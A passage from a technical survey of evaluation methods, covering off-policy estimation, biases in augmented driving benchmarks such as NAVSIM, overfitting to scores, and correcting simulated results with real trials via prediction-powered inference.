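Coverage now requires only that at least one of the two policies sometimes takes each action that the tested policy would take. Tucker and Joachims choose π₂ to minimise the variance of the estimate. If the average squared outcome is the same for every action, this means minimising the sum over actions of π(a|x)²/[(1 − α)π₀(a|x) + απ₂(a|x)]. The extra data then go mainly to actions that the tested policy takes often and the recording policy took rarely.

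Suppose the shop has a log of 900 visitors and can collect data from 100 more. If the old recommender serves them, the effective sample size for evaluating the new one is 155. If the new recommender serves them, it is 262. Showing B to all 100 is the best choice and gives 293. Running the new recommender is therefore not always the best way to evaluate it, because it shows some visitors A, which the log already covers well.

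Designing π₂ to fill the gaps in the log requires pooling. If the tester instead weighted each outcome by the policy that produced it, the best π₂ would be the same whatever the log contained.

Tucker and Joachims tested this on clicks from Yahoo's front page, where the site had chosen articles at random. They could therefore simulate other policies by keeping only the cases in which the random choice matched the policy's own. With 900 logged cases and 100 added ones, their method gave less variable estimates over a broad range of settings than collecting the added cases with the tested policy or at random. It had no advantage when the tested policy always chose the same article in a given situation, because collecting the added cases with that policy is then already optimal.

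The method assumes that people respond in the same way in both periods, so pooling last year's clicks with this week's could give a misleading estimate. It exposes real people to actions chosen for the information they provide, which is usually acceptable for news articles but may not be for medicines. A small randomised experiment can also help to correct an existing estimate.

### Algorithms that keep learning

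So far the tested policy has been fixed. But a recommender can also update itself after every click, so that its early choices affect the data it learns from later. Training it on 70% of a log and testing it on the remaining 30% doesn't show how well it would learn in use, because the recording policy chose all the actions in the training data.

Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Offline Evaluation of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, instead let the algorithm act and give it recorded outcomes that have the same probabilities as those it would have met in reality. They describe three ways of doing this:

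- The *queue method* sorts the records into piles, one for each combination of situation and action. When the algorithm chooses an action, it receives the next outcome from the matching pile and moves to the situation that followed.
- *Per-state rejection sampling* has one pile for each situation. It takes the next record and accepts it with probability w/M, where w is the importance weight of the recorded action and M is the largest weight that any action could have. It discards rejected records.
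- *Per-episode rejection sampling* accepts or rejects a whole run in the same way, using the product of the weights. If it rejects a run, it also undoes whatever the algorithm learned from it.

For the shop's recommenders, M is 8. Per-state rejection would accept all 100 records of B and about 25 of the 900 records of A, and discard the other 875. The accepted records would be 80% B and 20% A, the same proportions as the new recommender's.

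All three methods eventually run out of data because they use each record only once. Reusing an outcome would make the algorithm count the same evidence twice. The queue method stops when it needs a record from an empty queue, even if thousands of records remain in the others. Per-episode rejection works especially poorly for long runs. In the coin-toss example, it would accept only about one 50-step run in a million, so a log of 10,000 runs would probably yield none.

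Stopping early can also bias the results. Suppose the recording policy went left 99% of the time, while the algorithm goes left half the time. The record contains little about what happens after a right turn, so simulated runs that turn right tend to stop there. Most runs that reach the next step therefore went left, and if going left earns more reward, their average reward is too high. In per-episode rejection, keeping M fixed removes this bias by giving every run the same chance of acceptance, but Mandel and colleagues found that this version usually accepted hardly any runs.

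One test of the methods used records from 11,550 players of Treefrog Treasure, a game that teaches fractions. The algorithm chose settings for the game's exercises, and its reward depended on whether players improved and kept playing. In a version with four decisions per player and an algorithm that made fairly random choices, per-episode rejection could simulate an average of 261 players before the data ran out, and per-state rejection 174. The records could therefore be used to test only the start of the algorithm's learning.

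A fitted model of the environment doesn't run out of data, but its estimates can be misleading. In a small test problem with 100 recorded samples, a model's estimates were accurate at first but later showed the algorithm learning much faster than it really did. Per-state rejection was more accurate and stopped when it had no suitable data left.

The best method depends on the records. The queue method is useful when the recording policy's probabilities are unknown, as they often are for doctors' decisions. Per-state rejection works better for long runs but, like the queue method, requires the recorded situation to include everything that affects what happens next. Per-episode rejection doesn't have this requirement, and it works best for short runs.

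### Recommenders and language models since 2025

Recommender researchers now also use these estimators in live experiments. *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (2026) and *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) apply them to A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns users to one of two recommenders. If both recommenders would often show the same item, a click recorded under one also gives information about the other, so in principle the test can reach the same precision with fewer users.

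Importance weighting has done badly for language models, because the action is a whole reply and two models rarely write the same one. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) compared 13 estimators on five systems and 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chat models. Standard importance weighting with normalised weights put pairs of systems in the right order 38% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

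Landesberg and Narayan expected better results from a method that makes the weights more even. It raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the data to over 80%, but accuracy was still only 47%. A high effective sample size is not enough to show that an estimate is reliable, because evening out the weights doesn't add the replies that are missing from the log. To measure coverage directly, they defined a range of replies that included 90% of what the tested system would write. Only 19% to 49% of the logged replies fell within it, and they advise against relying on logged data when the figure is below 70%.

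The probabilities were also inaccurate. For a copy of the recording system, every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size should have been 100%, but the effective sample size was only 26%.

Having each system write new replies and scoring them with a calibrated judge model worked much better, averaging 94% accuracy. Adding a doubly robust correction from the log didn't help. This resembles OpenAI's approach of regenerating replies, and it is practical because writing another reply, unlike treating another patient, costs little. The 94% measures agreement with GPT-5's reference scores, not with real users' satisfaction. Landesberg and Narayan were also testing their own software. They think importance weighting may still work for short outputs, for nearly identical models, or when a model only has to choose among a few tools.

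## How an augmented test set can give the wrong verdict

When a log has a gap in coverage, the importance weights no longer average 1, which gives testers some warning. An augmented test set usually provides no such warning. It produces a score for every policy, including policies that would never encounter the cases in it. Some of the faults that make a score wrong affect all systems equally, while others favour one system over another.

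### Cases built around another driver

NAVSIM v2 places its displaced views around the point that the human driver reached and gives every planner the same views, so some planners start the second stage from positions they would not have reached. This probably helps bad planners most. Löwens and colleagues point out that every second-stage view starts from a position that obeys the traffic rules, so a planner's mistakes have less chance to compound. A cautious planner can be at a disadvantage, because the views show a car arriving at about the human's speed.

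A tester can gauge how serious the problem is by reporting how often each planner's first plan ends more than half a metre from the nearest view. If this happens in 5% of scenes for one planner and 40% for another, the comparison is doubtful. The tester could then render views around each planner's endpoints. This can reuse the reconstructed scenes, but the tester has to render and inspect new pictures for every planner, and the planners are no longer tested on the same cases. Rendering views around the endpoints of several very different planners would be a compromise that takes less work.

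A similar bias arises when testers choose scenes because one planner failed in them. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran several planners on such a test set in *When the Score Becomes the Target*. The set came from the closed-loop simulator WorldEngine, whose developers had picked scenes where their own planner failed. Suppose planners A and B each fail in 10% of all scenes, independently of each other. On the scenes where A failed, A succeeds in 0% and B in 90%, although they are equally good. Planners that resemble A will also look worse than they are. Such a set is good for finding faults, but for a fair comparison testers would have to add random scenes, or first run several different planners and collect their failures.

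### Distortions that the system trained on

Testers alter inputs to see how a system copes with something new. If the engineers trained the system on similarly altered data, the test partly measures how well it handles changes it has already seen, so the score is too high.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) studied this in image classifiers in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. Researchers often tested classifiers on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs corrupted in 15 ways, such as by noise, blur or fog. To keep the test fair, they left those exact corruptions out of the training data. But some training methods overlaid shifted copies of a picture, which looks much like motion blur. Networks trained this way did better on motion blur, even though it was not in their training data.

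Mintun and colleagues measured similarity by passing altered images through a network and recording how its internal features changed. For each test corruption, they measured the distance from its average effect on these features to the nearest of 100,000 alterations sampled from the training method. They then trained networks with 512 combinations of alterations on a smaller set of images. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, this distance had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the error rate. The error on one kind of noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

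The team then built a new test from ten corruptions that were unlike those in ImageNet-C but about equally hard for a network with ordinary training.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds patches of noise to the training images, beat ordinary training by 8.8 points on the old test but by only 1.1 points on the new one. It also fell behind AutoAugment on the new test, so the old test had ranked the two methods wrongly. Five networks that didn't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent rise in error.

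Training on augmented data is still common, and *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) calls it a dominant approach to making classifiers robust. In driving, the closest parallel is SimScale, which trains on almost the same grid of displaced views that navhard uses for testing. Testing SimScale at other offsets, with views from different rendering software, would help show how much of its score comes from familiarity with this kind of view.

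Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting the kinds of alteration as one splits data, and reserving some for the final test. The drawback is that engineers can't train on the reserved kinds, and there may be few kinds to begin with. The reserved kinds also have to look different from those in training, because alterations with different names or formulas can still look alike.

### References from a related planner

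Systems that resemble the source of a reference answer can score unfairly well. NAVSIM measures a planner's progress against that of a reference planner from the PDM family. On Cao and colleagues' navhard leaderboard, PDM-Closed, from the same family, scores 100 for progress in both stages, almost certainly because it is being compared with itself. The other planners score between 64 and 90.

Progress makes up 5/16 of the weighted part of the score. DrivoR scores 75.4 for progress in the first stage, so it loses about 7.7 points before penalties, while PDM-Closed loses none. If the reference were 10% slower, DrivoR would recover up to 2.6 of those points and PDM-Closed would still get full marks for progress. Their final scores differ by only 2.1 points, so the choice of reference could decide which of them ranks higher.

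The reference may not drive at the right speed either. ZTRS and SimScale made the least progress in the first stage (66.6 and 69.6), but scored 98.8 and 99.5 for avoiding collisions, compared with 94.4 for PDM-Closed. Their slowness may be sensible caution, yet it lowers their scores wherever the reference drove faster without a violation.

Rescoring the stored plans against a second, unrelated reference would reveal the bias, because the planner related to the first reference should then score lower. This needs no new planner runs, but someone has to build and check the second reference. There is a similar risk when a company uses one of its chat models to grade another, as OpenAI does, because the two may share blind spots. A grader from another developer can help, but people still have to label a sample of replies to show which grader is right.

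### Artefacts that affect one design more

Bad rendering affects some systems more than others. It can't affect PDM-Closed, which uses no images. Among planners that use camera images, one may rely on fine lane markings and another on the outlines of cars.

Cao and colleagues compared real and rendered images for only one planner, LTF, which scored 1.3 points lower on the rendered ones. Results for their own planner, NavFormer, show why testing one planner isn't enough. NavFormer matched LTF in avoiding collisions on real images, with 96.2 each, but scored 85.7 on the displaced views, compared with LTF's 77.7. NavFormer may recover better because it uses cameras all around the car, while LTF uses only forward-facing ones. It may also be less sensitive to rendering faults.

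For two planners A and B, a tester can measure

(rendered score of A − real score of A) − (rendered score of B − real score of B),

using views from the original camera positions. A result near zero means that rendering affects both about equally there. On navhard this takes at most 900 extra calls per planner, one for each real and each rendered image, which is cheap. At displaced positions, where faults are usually worse, the tester needs real photographs from a second drive.

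### The scenes that are missing

Testers have to drop scenes that the software can't reconstruct well and conversations that it can't replay. If these are also hard cases for the system being tested, every score will be too high.

Suppose 20% of scenes have wet roads, and a planner fails in 30% of those and 5% of the rest. Its true failure rate is 10%. If reflections spoil three quarters of the wet scenes and the tester drops them, the remaining scenes give a failure rate of 6.5%. Without information about the missing 15% of scenes, the tester can conclude only that the true rate lies between 5.5% (if the planner passes all of them) and 20.5% (if it fails all of them).

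The filters in NAVSIM v2 may also remove scenes on narrow streets, even though the images are fine. Where parked cars line the road, shifting the car by 1 or 2 m often puts it into one of them, so fewer than the required five views may remain. Slow scenes have fewer grid positions to start with, so they are more likely to fall below five.

The original photographs still exist for most dropped scenes, so a tester can run the first stage on them without rendering and compare the scores with those of the scenes that passed the filters. For conversations, the tester can compare the old model's recorded failures in the dropped conversations with those in the kept ones. This shows whether the dropped conversations were harder for the old model, though a new model may fail on different cases.

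If some wet scenes remain, the tester can also give them more weight. In the example, counting each one four times restores the true rate of 10%. The estimate will then be noisier because it depends heavily on a few scenes. It is also correct only if the remaining wet scenes are as hard as the removed ones, which is doubtful when the filter removed those with the strongest reflections.

### Nearby places and near-copies

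A system can also score well because it saw almost the same case in training. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) measured this overlap in two driving datasets by counting the test samples that lay within 5 m of a training sample.

| Data | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 79.4% | 85.5% |
| Argoverse 2 | 45.0% | 41.9% |

In the original splits of nuScenes and Argoverse 2, each drive belongs to a single set, but different drives often pass the same place. This matters greatly for networks that draw a map of the road from camera images. Lilja and colleagues split the data again so that training and testing used separate areas of the same cities. The score of MapTRv2, one of the best methods, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 out of 100 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2.

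With the original division, one network drew a road edge that was completely hidden from the cameras, apparently because it had recognised the place and remembered the map. Training MapTRv2 on about four times as many frames from the same drives also suggested memorisation, since it raised the nuScenes score by up to 24.9 points with the original division but by at most 0.7 with separate areas.

The ranking of the methods hardly changed, but some conclusions about how to build them did. Training MapTRv2 to estimate depth had seemed to clearly improve its results on nuScenes, but most of that improvement disappeared when the training and test areas were separate.

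Planners may be less affected by memorised places. When Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data and tested the planner only there, it scored 42.7, compared with 39.0 when Pittsburgh was included. A similar test on Bench2Drive gave 61.2 and 61.0 respectively. These results suggest that memorised places are not the main reason for DrivoR's high scores, but they cover only one planner design.

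Augmentation can make leakage worse, because a view shifted by half a metre is nearly a copy of the original. If a developer generates variants first and then splits them at random, most test cases will have a near-copy in the training data. To prevent this, the developer has to split the recorded data before generating variants, by place for driving and by conversation or user for chat. This leaves less training data near the test area and means retraining existing systems.

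### Twelve views of one scene

The 5,462 rendered views in navhard show only 450 scenes. If a truck blocks the road in a scene, it blocks the road in every view of that scene, and a planner that fails from one position will often fail from another. Treating the views as independent makes the score look far more precise than it is.

Suppose there are N cases, with m variants of each scene, and the scores of two variants of a scene have a correlation of ρ. If a single score has variance s², their unweighted average has variance

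s²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/N.

For independent cases, it would be s²/N. The test therefore contains as much information as

N_eff = N/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent cases. In navhard, m averages 12.1. With an assumed ρ of 0.5, N_eff is 5,462/6.57, or about 830. The answer depends a good deal on ρ, being about 1,690 if ρ is 0.2 and 550 if it is 0.8. Scenes with unequal numbers of views reduce it a little further.

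If a planner stays on the road in 90% of the views, the 95% confidence interval is ±0.8 points if we treat the views as independent, but ±2.0 points if we use the effective sample size, N_eff, of 830. Rendering more views of the same scenes barely narrows the interval, because N_eff can't exceed 900, the number of scenes divided by ρ (the correlation between results from the same scene).

NAVSIM's weighting reduces the information further. In the earlier example with five views side by side, the nearest got 60% of the weight and the next got 28%. If every scene had those weights, N_eff would be about 620 at ρ = 0.5. If one view got nearly all the weight in each scene, N_eff would be 450.

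The tester can avoid estimating ρ by resampling whole scenes:

1. Draw 450 scenes at random from the 450, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all the views of each drawn scene and recompute the complete score, including the weights.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

To compare two planners, the tester uses the same drawn scenes for both and records the difference in their scores. If several scenes come from one drive, resampling whole drives is safer. These calculations use stored scores and cost almost nothing, but narrowing the interval costs money because it requires new scenes.

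Zhu and colleagues resampled by scene and by drive to compute intervals for the score changes. In their two-stage NAVSIM tests, further training changed three planners' scores by −0.8, −0.8 and +0.3 points out of 100, and all three intervals included zero. A fourth planner, NoRD, gained 7.9 points, clearly more than chance would explain.

Testers of language models make the same mistake when they sample several replies to each question and count each reply as a separate case. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing these models, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that the correct standard error can be more than three times the usual one.

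### Choosing on the same benchmark again and again

Even a test set with none of these faults becomes less reliable as developers keep using it. Suppose a team tests 20 equally good versions of a planner and keeps the one with the highest score. If chance shifts each version's score independently, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner will on average look 1.9 points better than it is, or 2.5 points better if the team tests 100 versions. Adding more views of the same scenes hardly reduces this error, and rerunning the same test doesn't reveal it because the winner can get the same lucky score again.

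Testing the chosen version once on new scenes removes the advantage it gained from selection. The 2025 NAVSIM challenges used a private test set, which makes such selection harder. But developers can still select on a private set if they can submit many versions and see every score, so organisers have to limit submissions or pay for new scenes.

Developers can also train a planner directly on the score, which teaches it to exploit whatever the score leaves out. Zhu and colleagues looked for such gaps in the first NAVSIM score, which gives no weight to driving on the correct side of the road. They built 42 pairs of similar paths in which one path of each pair ran against the traffic, for 8.8 m on average. The scores differed by only 0.002 points out of 100.

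They then compared planners before and after training that used this score or a close variant as a reward. The smaller ReCogDrive model's score rose from 86.3 to 90.5, but its score for driving in the correct direction fell from 98.0 to 96.7. Its planned paths also became much less smooth, with more than three times as much variation in heading. The simulated car follows a plan through a controller that smooths out this variation, so it had little effect on the score. NoRD, which started from a much lower score, improved in both direction and smoothness, so training on the score doesn't always do harm.

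NAVSIM v2 does penalise driving against the traffic and checks whether successive plans agree. After the further training, ReCogDrive's first-stage score for that agreement fell from 76.4 to 32.9 on NAVSIM v2's two-stage test, and its final score didn't improve. The broader score therefore exposed the problem, but developers can train on it too. Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing the underlying measurements alongside the total and checking the score again after anyone optimises for it.

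### Which biases change the ranking

Suppose a system's measured score is its true score plus b + e, where b is the same for every system and e varies between systems. Subtracting one system's score from another's cancels b but leaves the difference in e. A bias shared by all systems therefore preserves their ranking, though it makes their scores inaccurate as measures of true performance. Leakage in nuScenes came close to this case, since removing it lowered every mapping method's score substantially but mostly preserved their order.

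A bias shared by all planners can still hide differences between them if it pushes scores towards the maximum. On the first version of NAVSIM, a planner that used memories of earlier drives instead of cameras scored 91.1 and the human driver scored 94.8, so even a planner that reacts perfectly to traffic has little room to score higher.

That memory planner also shows how a bias that varies by system can reverse a ranking. On 14 scenes in the RealEngine simulator, it scored 87.1 in an open-loop test, while the same planner with cameras scored 86.6. In closed loop, it scored 72.3 and the version with cameras scored 88.2. The open-loop test helped the planner without cameras much more, probably because it could infer what to do next from the human driver's initial speed. Fourteen scenes is a small sample, but the change is large and fits the memory planner's poor result on Bench2Drive.

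Zhu and colleagues found reversals with a less obvious cause, the way the simulated car carries out a plan. They ran five pairs of planners on 288 WorldEngine scenes, replacing each plan after half a second. In one version, a controller steered a model of the car along the plan. In the other, called playback, the simulator placed the car at the exact positions in the plan. The table shows how many points out of 100 each optimised planner gained over its original.

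| Planner | Gain with controller | Gain with playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller | +21.8 | −23.6 |
| ReCogDrive, larger | +15.8 | −20.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | +13.6 | −38.8 |
| NoRD | +18.6 | +15.6 |
| TOAD | +7.3 | +9.3 |

For three of the five, whether optimisation appeared to help or harm depended on whether the test used the controller or playback. With playback, the optimised Qwen-Drive left the road in 111 scenes and the original in 26. With the controller, the optimised version left the road in 27 scenes and the original in 66.

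A test of single plans would have missed this. When Zhu and colleagues made the optimised Qwen-Drive keep its first plan, switching to playback changed its score by only half a point. The damage came from replanning. In an earlier run with playback, each plan usually had the car slow down later on. But in about two thirds of the scenes, every new plan set a higher speed than the previous plan had set for the same moment.

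A real car can't jump to the planned position, so the controller is probably the more realistic of the two. The reversals therefore don't show that the optimised planners would drive worse on the road. But neither simulator exactly reproduces a particular car's steering and brakes, and a tester who ran only one would not have known that the verdict depended on which one they used. Running both on the same scenes doubles the simulation time. If the ranking changes, the tester has to find out which version is closer to the real car before choosing a planner.

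## Checking and correcting augmented tests with real outcomes

A tester needs real outcomes to find out which of two simulators is more accurate. The number needed depends on what the test is for. A team that wants to weed out bad planners needs only a test whose scores correlate with real performance. A team choosing between its two best planners needs a test that ranks them correctly. A team deciding whether a planner is safe enough to release needs a calibrated test, because a failure rate of 1% may be acceptable and one of 3% may not.

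A high correlation doesn't guarantee either of the other two. Here are five invented planners:

| Planner | Real success rate | Success rate in the test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% |
| B | 40% | 35% |
| C | 60% | 40% |
| D | 85% | 75% |
| E | 90% | 60% |

The correlation and the rank correlation between the two columns are both 0.90. Yet a team that picked the planner with the highest test score would choose D, although E is better. The correlation is high because the test separates the two good planners from the three weaker ones. The test is also badly calibrated, with a score 30 points too low for E and 10 points too high for A.

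The correlations of up to 0.77 in the CARLA study and 0.89 for pseudo-simulation were calculated across dozens of systems of very different quality. After a release, OpenAI checked calibration by comparing forecast rates with observed rates.

Checking the ranking of systems that perform similarly takes far more real data. If one planner fails in 2% of drives and another in 3%, a tester needs about 1,900 real drives with each to have even a 50% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level.

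### BridgeSim and longer drives

In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared open-loop scores with closed-loop driving. They converted 421 scenes from NAVSIM's navhard set into MetaDrive, the simulator comma.ai had used, and let planners drive through them. The closed-loop score is the share of the route completed times the average driving quality along the way.

The team calculated the correlation between the planners' open-loop scores over four seconds and their closed-loop scores over 4, 8, 12 and 16 seconds. The open-loop scores predicted the closed-loop scores over four seconds, which is as far ahead as the planners plan, but the correlation fell sharply for longer drives. These correlations are based on only five planners, so even a measured correlation of 0.9 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.99.

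Results for individual planners are easier to interpret. DiffusionDriveV2 is a version of the planner DiffusionDrive trained further with an open-loop score as the reward. It beats the original on NAVSIM, but in eight-second closed-loop drives with recorded traffic it scored 29.8 to the original's 43.3, mostly because it completed less of its route. The original also scored higher with IDM traffic and with vehicles made to create dangerous situations.

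DrivoR and LTF also reversed order. DrivoR scored 54.5 on the navhard leaderboard and LTF 25.1, but in BridgeSim LTF scored 50.1 and DrivoR 42.8. The images may be part of the reason, because MetaDrive draws its own and both planners were trained on real photographs. When Zhao and colleagues changed only the images and kept the car on its recorded path, planning became much worse. A network that adjusted the image features recovered much of the loss. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the larger problem is training on fixed plans without feedback. But the LTF and DrivoR scores appear to come from planners without the adjustment, so unfamiliar images could still explain why their order changed.

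The team also raised DiffusionDriveV2's score from 29.8 to 61.5 without retraining the planner. Besides adjusting the features, they changed how the planner chose among its proposed paths and let it keep an earlier plan when no new one was better. This suggests the planner could already propose better paths than the ones it chose. However, the new selection rule used nearly the same measures as the final score, and it assumed an accurate map and known speeds for the other vehicles.

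*Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts comma.ai's openpilot for a contest in a simulator with reconstructed streets, also finds that NAVSIM scores only weakly reflect closed-loop driving. These comparisons show that two kinds of test disagree, but none includes the real driving trials a tester needs to find out which test is wrong and by how much.

### Correcting a simulated failure rate

Suppose a planner fails in 4% of 10,000 simulated cases. The tester draws another 200 cases at random and runs each one both in reality and in the simulator. The planner fails in 12 of the real runs and 8 of the simulated ones, and 6 cases fail both ways. In these cases the simulator's failure rate was 2 percentage points too low, so the tester adds 2 points to the large simulated result:

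corrected rate = 4% + (12 − 8)/200 = 6%.

Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. With S for a simulated result and Y for a real one (1 for a failure, 0 for a success), the estimate from N simulated cases and n pairs is

(1/N) Σ Sⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − Sᵢ).

This correction resembles the doubly robust estimate, with the simulator in place of the fitted model. The real trials alone would also give 12/200 = 6%, but only because the simulated rate is 4% in both sets. If the simulator had produced 10 failures among the 200 cases, those cases would have been slightly harder than usual, and the corrected rate would be 4% + (12 − 10)/200 = 5%.

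The benefit is a smaller standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance. For the real trials alone, it is √(0.06 × 0.94/200), or 1.7 points. For the corrected estimate, it depends on how much Y − S varies. This difference is +1 in the 6 cases that failed only in reality, −1 in the 2 that failed only in simulation, and 0 in the other 192. Its variance is 8/200 − 0.02² = 0.0396, and the standard error is

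√(0.0396/200 + 0.04 × 0.96/10,000) = 1.4 points.

The tester would need about 280 real trials instead of 200 to reach this precision without the simulator. More simulations would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would reduce the standard error only from 1.42 to 1.41 points.

The original figure of 4% had a much smaller standard error, 0.2 points, but that measures only the uncertainty about the simulator's own failure rate. The 200 pairs don't prove that the simulator underestimates the real failure rate, because the difference of 2 points has a standard error of 1.4 and could be due to chance.

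### Agreement case by case

The gain depends on whether the simulator fails in the same cases as the real system. The next table keeps the 12 real and 8 simulated failures and varies only the number of cases that fail in both. The estimate from the real trials alone has a standard error of 1.7 points in every row.

| Shared failures | Correlation between Y and S | Standard error, plain correction | Standard error, best β |
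|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 0 | −0.05 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

A tester who compared only the overall rates, 6% and 4%, would think these four simulators were equally good. When the simulator and the real trials share no failures, the plain correction is worse than using the real trials alone, because it adds the simulator's noise to theirs.

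The last column uses a *control variate*, an older statistical method that multiplies every simulated result by a factor β before applying the correction. Setting β to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 leaves only the real trials. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with the best β, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × [1 − ρ²N/(N + n)] × Var(Y),

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. In the main example, ρ is 0.59 and the method removes about a third of the variance. With the exact β, the estimate can't be noisier than the real trials alone, but in practice the tester has to estimate β from the data.

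This ρ measures agreement across cases for one policy, while the correlations in the CARLA study and BridgeSim measure agreement across policies. A simulator that ranks policies correctly can still fail to predict which drives will go wrong, and then it isn't useful for this correction.

### Trials with cars and robots

Luo and colleagues tested the method on real driving logs paired with simulated reconstructions of the same drives. For intersections, they used 138 pairs and 781 additional simulated drives to estimate the average distance to the nearest vehicle. The real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995, and the correction reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. Achieving the same variance with real drives alone would have required 807 of them.

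These were favourable conditions. The same policy drove in the logs and in the simulator, so the simulated car probably stayed close to the recorded path, where reconstructions are most accurate. The distance to the nearest vehicle can also be measured on every drive, whereas a failure rate is harder to estimate because most drives contain no failure.

The method can also estimate a closed-loop result with the help of an open-loop test, which takes less compute. In nuPlan scenes near long vehicles, Luo and colleagues estimated how far planned paths differed from the recorded ones. Open-loop and closed-loop results correlated at 0.79 across cases. With 1,669 additional open-loop runs, 350 closed-loop runs gave an estimate as precise as 715 closed-loop runs would have given alone. An open-loop test may therefore help estimate one planner's closed-loop result even if it ranks planners badly.

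In a test of how closely a four-legged robot followed speed commands, the correlation between simulated and real errors was only 0.07 over 200 pairs, so the correction reduced the variance by just 0.3%. The team then used 50 of the pairs to train a small model that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but left only 150 pairs for the estimate, and the variance fell by just 6%.

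Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm. They wanted to know how well a policy trained to put a toy tomato on a plate handled other objects. They tested about 120 objects both on the real robot and in simulation. For each estimate, they drew 60 of these at random and added up to 700 others that they had tested only in simulation. Averaged over 100 such draws, the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.72, and the width of the 90% confidence interval for the mean score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.187 to 0.160. The same precision therefore took over a quarter fewer real trials than real testing alone.

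A second policy, trained on several objects, started from one of four positions. The correlation was 0.59, and the method saved over a fifth of the real trials. When the team left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the savings disappeared. The simulator had apparently predicted that one position was difficult, but not which objects would cause trouble in the easier ones.

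Badithela and colleagues point out that the confidence intervals Luo and colleagues use with control variates can be too narrow, because they rely on a variance estimated from a small number of pairs. In a comparison between two simulators, these intervals contained the true value less often as the team added simulated trials. Badithela and colleagues' own intervals are valid for any number of trials, provided that the real and simulated cases come from the same distribution. Their robot experiment met this condition only roughly, because the real objects were mostly toy kitchen items and the additional simulated ones came from an online library.

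If the two distributions differ, the pairs correct realism error but not placement error. In the planner example, suppose the tester had filled the 10,000 simulated cases with difficult scenes and measured a 7% failure rate. The formula would add the same 2 points and give 9%, although the true rate in ordinary driving is about 6%. The tester has to draw both sets from the deployment distribution or weight them to match it.

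Rare failures are a harder problem. If a planner fails once in 10,000 drives, 200 real drives have only a 2% chance of including a failure. If the simulator also produces no failures in those cases, the correction and its estimated standard error are both zero. The tester would then report the simulator's failure rate as if real trials had confirmed it.

### When users choose their own model

A company that offers several chat models logs many real outcomes, such as users' ratings, but these can be misleading if users choose the model themselves. Suppose half the users are lenient and give every reply 0.8, and the other half are strict and give every reply 0.5. Four in five lenient users choose model A, and four in five strict users choose model B. In the log, A's average rating is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74 and B's is 0.56, although the models are equally good. Importance weighting can't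 correct this if the log doesn't show which users are strict.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, propose combining the log with a small experiment and a replay. In the experiment, the company assigns models to users at random, so lenient users are no more likely to get A than B. It could simply compare the average ratings, but with 20 models and 200 ratings, each model would have only about ten. Jin and Syrgkanis use the data more efficiently:

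1. From the experiment, they estimate r(x, m), the average rating that users give to reply m to request x, whichever model wrote it.
2. They replay each model on stored requests to see what it would write.
3. They apply r to these replies and average the results for each model.

Every rating in the experiment thus helps evaluate every model. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and the replay are enough to determine each model's value under several assumptions. The replay has to produce the same kinds of replies as the real product, and the experiment has to include replies like those being scored. The requests in both must come from the same population. Users must also rate the reply itself, without being influenced by a famous brand name or a slow response.

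One assumption is that a user's hidden preferences may affect the choice of model and the rating, but not what the model writes in response to a given request. This rules out long conversations, because a strict user's complaints change the later replies. The environment errors in OpenAI's replays would also violate the assumptions.

The large log can make the estimates less noisy, although the proof doesn't depend on it. For example, a tester can fit a first version of r to the log, then use the experiment to correct it. The tester can also pool both sources and choose the log's weight by checking predictions against held-out randomised ratings.

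Jin and Syrgkanis tested six methods on summaries that 20 models wrote of 48 news articles. A language model rated each summary for qualities such as accuracy and brevity, and four invented types of user weighted these qualities differently. The log and the experiment were random samples from the same ratings, but users chose their own model only in the log. Each method then recommended a model for each article. The table shows how far the average rating fell below that of the best possible choices, on a scale from 0 to 1.

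| Ratings in the log | Ratings in the experiment | Loss using only the experiment | Loss with the best method using the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

The log helped when the experiment had only 20 ratings, but not when it had 200. A method that used the log alone came within 0.0003 of the best log-based result in all four settings. The biased choices in this log evidently did little harm, so the benchmark is a weak test of how well the experiment corrects such bias.

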